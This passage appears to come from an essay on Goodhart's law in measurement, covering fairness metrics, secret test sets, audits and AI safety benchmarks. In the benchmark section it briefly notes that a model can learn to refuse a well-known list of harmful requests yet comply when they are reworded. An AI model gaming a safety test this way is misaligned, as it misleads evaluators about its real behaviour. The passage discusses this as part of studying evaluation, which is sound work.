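Four metrics with independent errors leave a variance of 0.25. With a correlation of 0.5, they leave 0.625.

| Metrics averaged | Error variance, independent errors | Error variance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

If the errors of a hundred metrics have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average is slightly less accurate than the average of two metrics with independent errors. Suppose the goal and each metric's error are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An average score of 4 on four metrics then implies an expected goal value of 3.2 if the errors are independent, but only about 2.5 if their correlation is 0.5. A score of 4 on a single metric implies an expected value of 2.

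Fairness metrics often share a source of error. True positive rates, false positive rates, precision and calibration all inherit any bias in the recorded outcome, and averaging them cannot remove it.

Popular metrics also overlap in what they measure. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found average odds difference and related metrics in 26 studies, statistical parity difference in 25, equal opportunity difference in 24 and disparate impact in 13. Statistical parity difference subtracts one group's selection rate from another's, and disparate impact divides the same two rates. Equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, and average odds difference averages that gap with the gap in false positive rates. A report that includes all four metrics therefore compares groups on only three rates.

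People can also optimise an average. A company that needs an average of 80 on four tests can score 100 on the three that are cheapest to pass and 20 on the fourth. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining metrics into a single score, and reporting the four scores separately would at least make the 20 visible. A regulator could instead set a minimum for each test, but then a system that fails any one test fails overall, so bad luck matters more. If a good system has a 10% chance of failing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all.

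### Measures held back from developers

A measure is harder to game if developers do not know it in advance. Suppose the law requires a company to carry out ten checks a year, and an inspector examines three. If the company knows which three, it can skip the other seven without being caught. If the inspector picks the three at random at the end of the year, a company that skips one check each year has a 30% chance of being caught in any given year, and an 83% chance of being caught at least once in five years. If the company cares only about expected cost, a fine would deter it if the fine were more than about 3.3 times what the company saves by skipping the check.

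An evaluator can similarly keep test questions secret so that a developer cannot train a model on them. Manheim warns that this protection tends to weaken over time. People infer what the evaluator rewards, and officials whose own performance depends on good results have a reason to leak the details. Secrecy works best for a test that the evaluator replaces after one use, as exam boards do each year.

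Keeping test questions secret makes an evaluation less transparent. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good, and a developer that fails may not learn why. People also tend to see a hidden standard as unfair, and a corrupt evaluator could change it to favour a friend. These objections are especially strong when the measure decides something about a person. An applicant has a better claim to know how an employer will judge them than a software company has to know which test cases an auditor will run.

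An evaluator can avoid part of this drawback by publishing what it measures, the scoring rule and some sample questions, and keeping only the real questions secret until after the test. It can also choose the metrics or their weights in advance and leave a sealed copy with an independent body. The developer then can't prepare for that particular choice, and the evaluator can't later pick whichever metrics produce the result it wants.

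New York City's Local Law 144 announces a single metric in advance. This makes the results easy to compare, but it also means vendors know exactly which number to improve.

### Qualitative accounts, affected people and outside audits

Qualitative accounts help because nobody can choose a metric for a problem they haven't thought of. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who makes this argument for research with users. In the English hospitals, for example, a count of patients seen within four hours doesn't include someone waiting in an ambulance outside. A few interviews could reveal that patients were being kept there, but it would take a count to show how common this was.

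People affected by a system also tend to want different metrics from those that researchers use. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise ranked fairness metrics. None put demographic parity first, only one chose equal opportunity and only one chose equalized odds, and they did not agree on any alternative. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose among eight metrics or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definitions 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Many chose different metrics for different personal characteristics, and ten used three different ones.

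These studies are good evidence that developers shouldn't assume they know what the public wants, but they don't show that the public's choices lead to better results. Counterfactual fairness, for example, turned university admissions into a lottery in a simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues. Participants should see consequences like this before they choose. Given the lack of agreement, someone still has to take responsibility for the decision after consulting the public.

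Outside audits are a useful addition to the framework because they can reveal problems that a vendor would have little reason to publish. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* tested two systems that infer personality, Humantic AI and Crystal, and concluded that neither was reliable enough to count as a valid personality test.

But auditors use metrics too, so Goodhart's law can also affect audits, as *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* acknowledges. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* adds that developers often set an audit's scope in advance and limit it to performance across legally protected groups. Such an audit has the same blind spots as the developer. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, recommends that the people most likely to be harmed take part directly in audits, and that auditors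 consider real incidents. Both would give the auditor information that the developer did not select.

### What practitioners measure

Many development teams have the opposite problem and barely measure fairness at all. Of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, only three reported using explicit fairness metrics, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Eleven used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in, and twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, though some people fit more than one description. One interviewee initially said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

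Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, like an overall fidelity score, it can hide bad results for a small group. A model that is right for 874 of 950 people in one group and 26 of 50 in another has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy for the smaller group is only 52%.

When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 interviewees left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" compared with product features. The researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and some of them worked on subjects such as wireless communication, where fairness between groups may rarely arise, so these counts don't describe the industry as a whole. They do suggest that it is too early to warn some teams about over-optimising fairness metrics. Those teams would learn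 more from calculating a simple metric and using it as a diagnostic.

### AI safety benchmarks

Developers of AI models face similar problems when they measure safety. They often use benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks that allow people to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and classified the risks that each one covers:

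| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Risks defined in advance, with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| New examples of a risk that researchers already expect | 33 |
| Problems known from other research but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody anticipated | 2 |

If a developer runs twenty benchmarks from the first row, all twenty may share a blind spot. Fixed questions are also easy to optimise for. A model can learn to refuse a well-known list of harmful requests and still comply when someone rewords them. Yu and colleagues recommend searching automatically for new failures and giving outsiders a way to submit the ones they find. Only 72 of the benchmarks documented their own blind spots.

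The scores are also crude. In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A model that gives one person instructions for a weapon could therefore get the same score as a model that gives one person a rude reply.

A pass rate also depends on which questions the benchmark's designers included, not on how often people ask them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below applies their formula to their data.

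| Type of request | Share refused | Requests per million | Not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by only 13 percentage points, but the estimated number of requests that get through differs by a factor of about 800. The paper prints different results for the last two rows. Those results fit its formula only if the two request rates are swapped, so it is unclear which type of request is more common. The calculation also ignores severity, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. The calculation is more informative than a refusal rate alone, but it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

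The review classifies benchmarks by how they work but doesn't test which ones predict real harm. It still gives good reason not to treat a high average across many benchmarks as proof of safety. The benchmarks are more useful for finding real weaknesses, because passing them covers only the risks that someone thought to include.

### Whether to formalise values at all

Defenders of formal metrics argue that an outsider can check a number but not an intuition, such as a manager's feeling that an applicant would not fit in. Anyone with the data can recalculate an impact ratio, for example. Cyffers defends differential privacy on similar grounds. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, add that formal models can bring out legitimate disagreements about what fairness means. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health programme supports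 the case for formal metrics, because statistics exposed a bias that doctors' judgement had done little to correct.

The main weakness of this defence is that recalculating a number only confirms the arithmetic. Fish and Stark also ask for a reasonable relation between the model and the value, and a use that supports the value. Calculation cannot establish either, and a precise score can discourage people from checking for them. The defence therefore works best for metrics whose users also publish the assumptions behind them.

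Datta and colleagues would instead build methods for each setting. For privacy, an employee might describe a project's information flows using contextual integrity and then set the project's privacy requirements. For transparency, developers would find out what each audience needs and test explanations with those people. Tailoring methods to the setting fits the evidence that people prefer different fairness metrics for different characteristics.

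However, a method built for one hospital may be hard to compare with another hospital's, and its developers can tailor it to produce a good result. Such a method also costs more, and Datta and colleagues found no rigorous real-world example showing that the extra work is worthwhile. A regulator could reduce the first two problems by requiring a few common figures from everyone and letting each organisation add its own.

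The scholar Ben Green starts from the inequality instead of the algorithm. His "substantive algorithmic fairness", as Datta and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality.
2. Identify reforms that could remedy it.
3. Consider whether an algorithm could help those reforms.

For the health programme, someone following these steps would begin with Black patients' worse access to care. Reforms might include more clinics or easier appointments. An algorithm could help find patients who need care but have not received it, or the health system might decide to spend the money on doctors instead. Measuring the fairness of the existing programme would never lead to that option, because the metric is calculated for a fixed, limited number of places.

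The people responsible for an algorithm often can't carry out the reforms that Green's approach calls for. A bank can't repair unequal schooling, but it still has to decide on loan applications. People also disagree about which inequalities are unjust and what would remedy them. The approach is therefore much more useful to a government or health system deciding whether to introduce an algorithm than to an auditor who must judge an existing one within a month.

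Fish and Stark report that some critics go further and call for abandoning formal modelling altogether in some sectors. Manheim generally favours metrics but accepts that leaving part of a system unmeasured can be better than measuring it in a way that makes it worse. He cites research by Rasul and colleagues in which civil servants were more effective when they had more autonomy, which is hard to combine with close measurement.

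The strongest objection is that people who use discretion without metrics are hard to hold to account. A manager who decides by instinct can favour friends or reject one group more often, and a rejected applicant has little chance of proving it. Subjective ratings can also be gamed, since employees can flatter the people who rate them.

An organisation can partly avoid this problem by leaving a decision to human judgement while still measuring the results. For example, a school could refuse to let any score determine which pupils it excludes, but still count exclusions by race and investigate large differences. Because the school would use the count only to look for problems, teachers would have less reason to manipulate it than if their pay depended on it. This won't satisfy people who object to classifying pupils by race, but without some such record the school could not tell whether its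 teachers were treating pupils equally.
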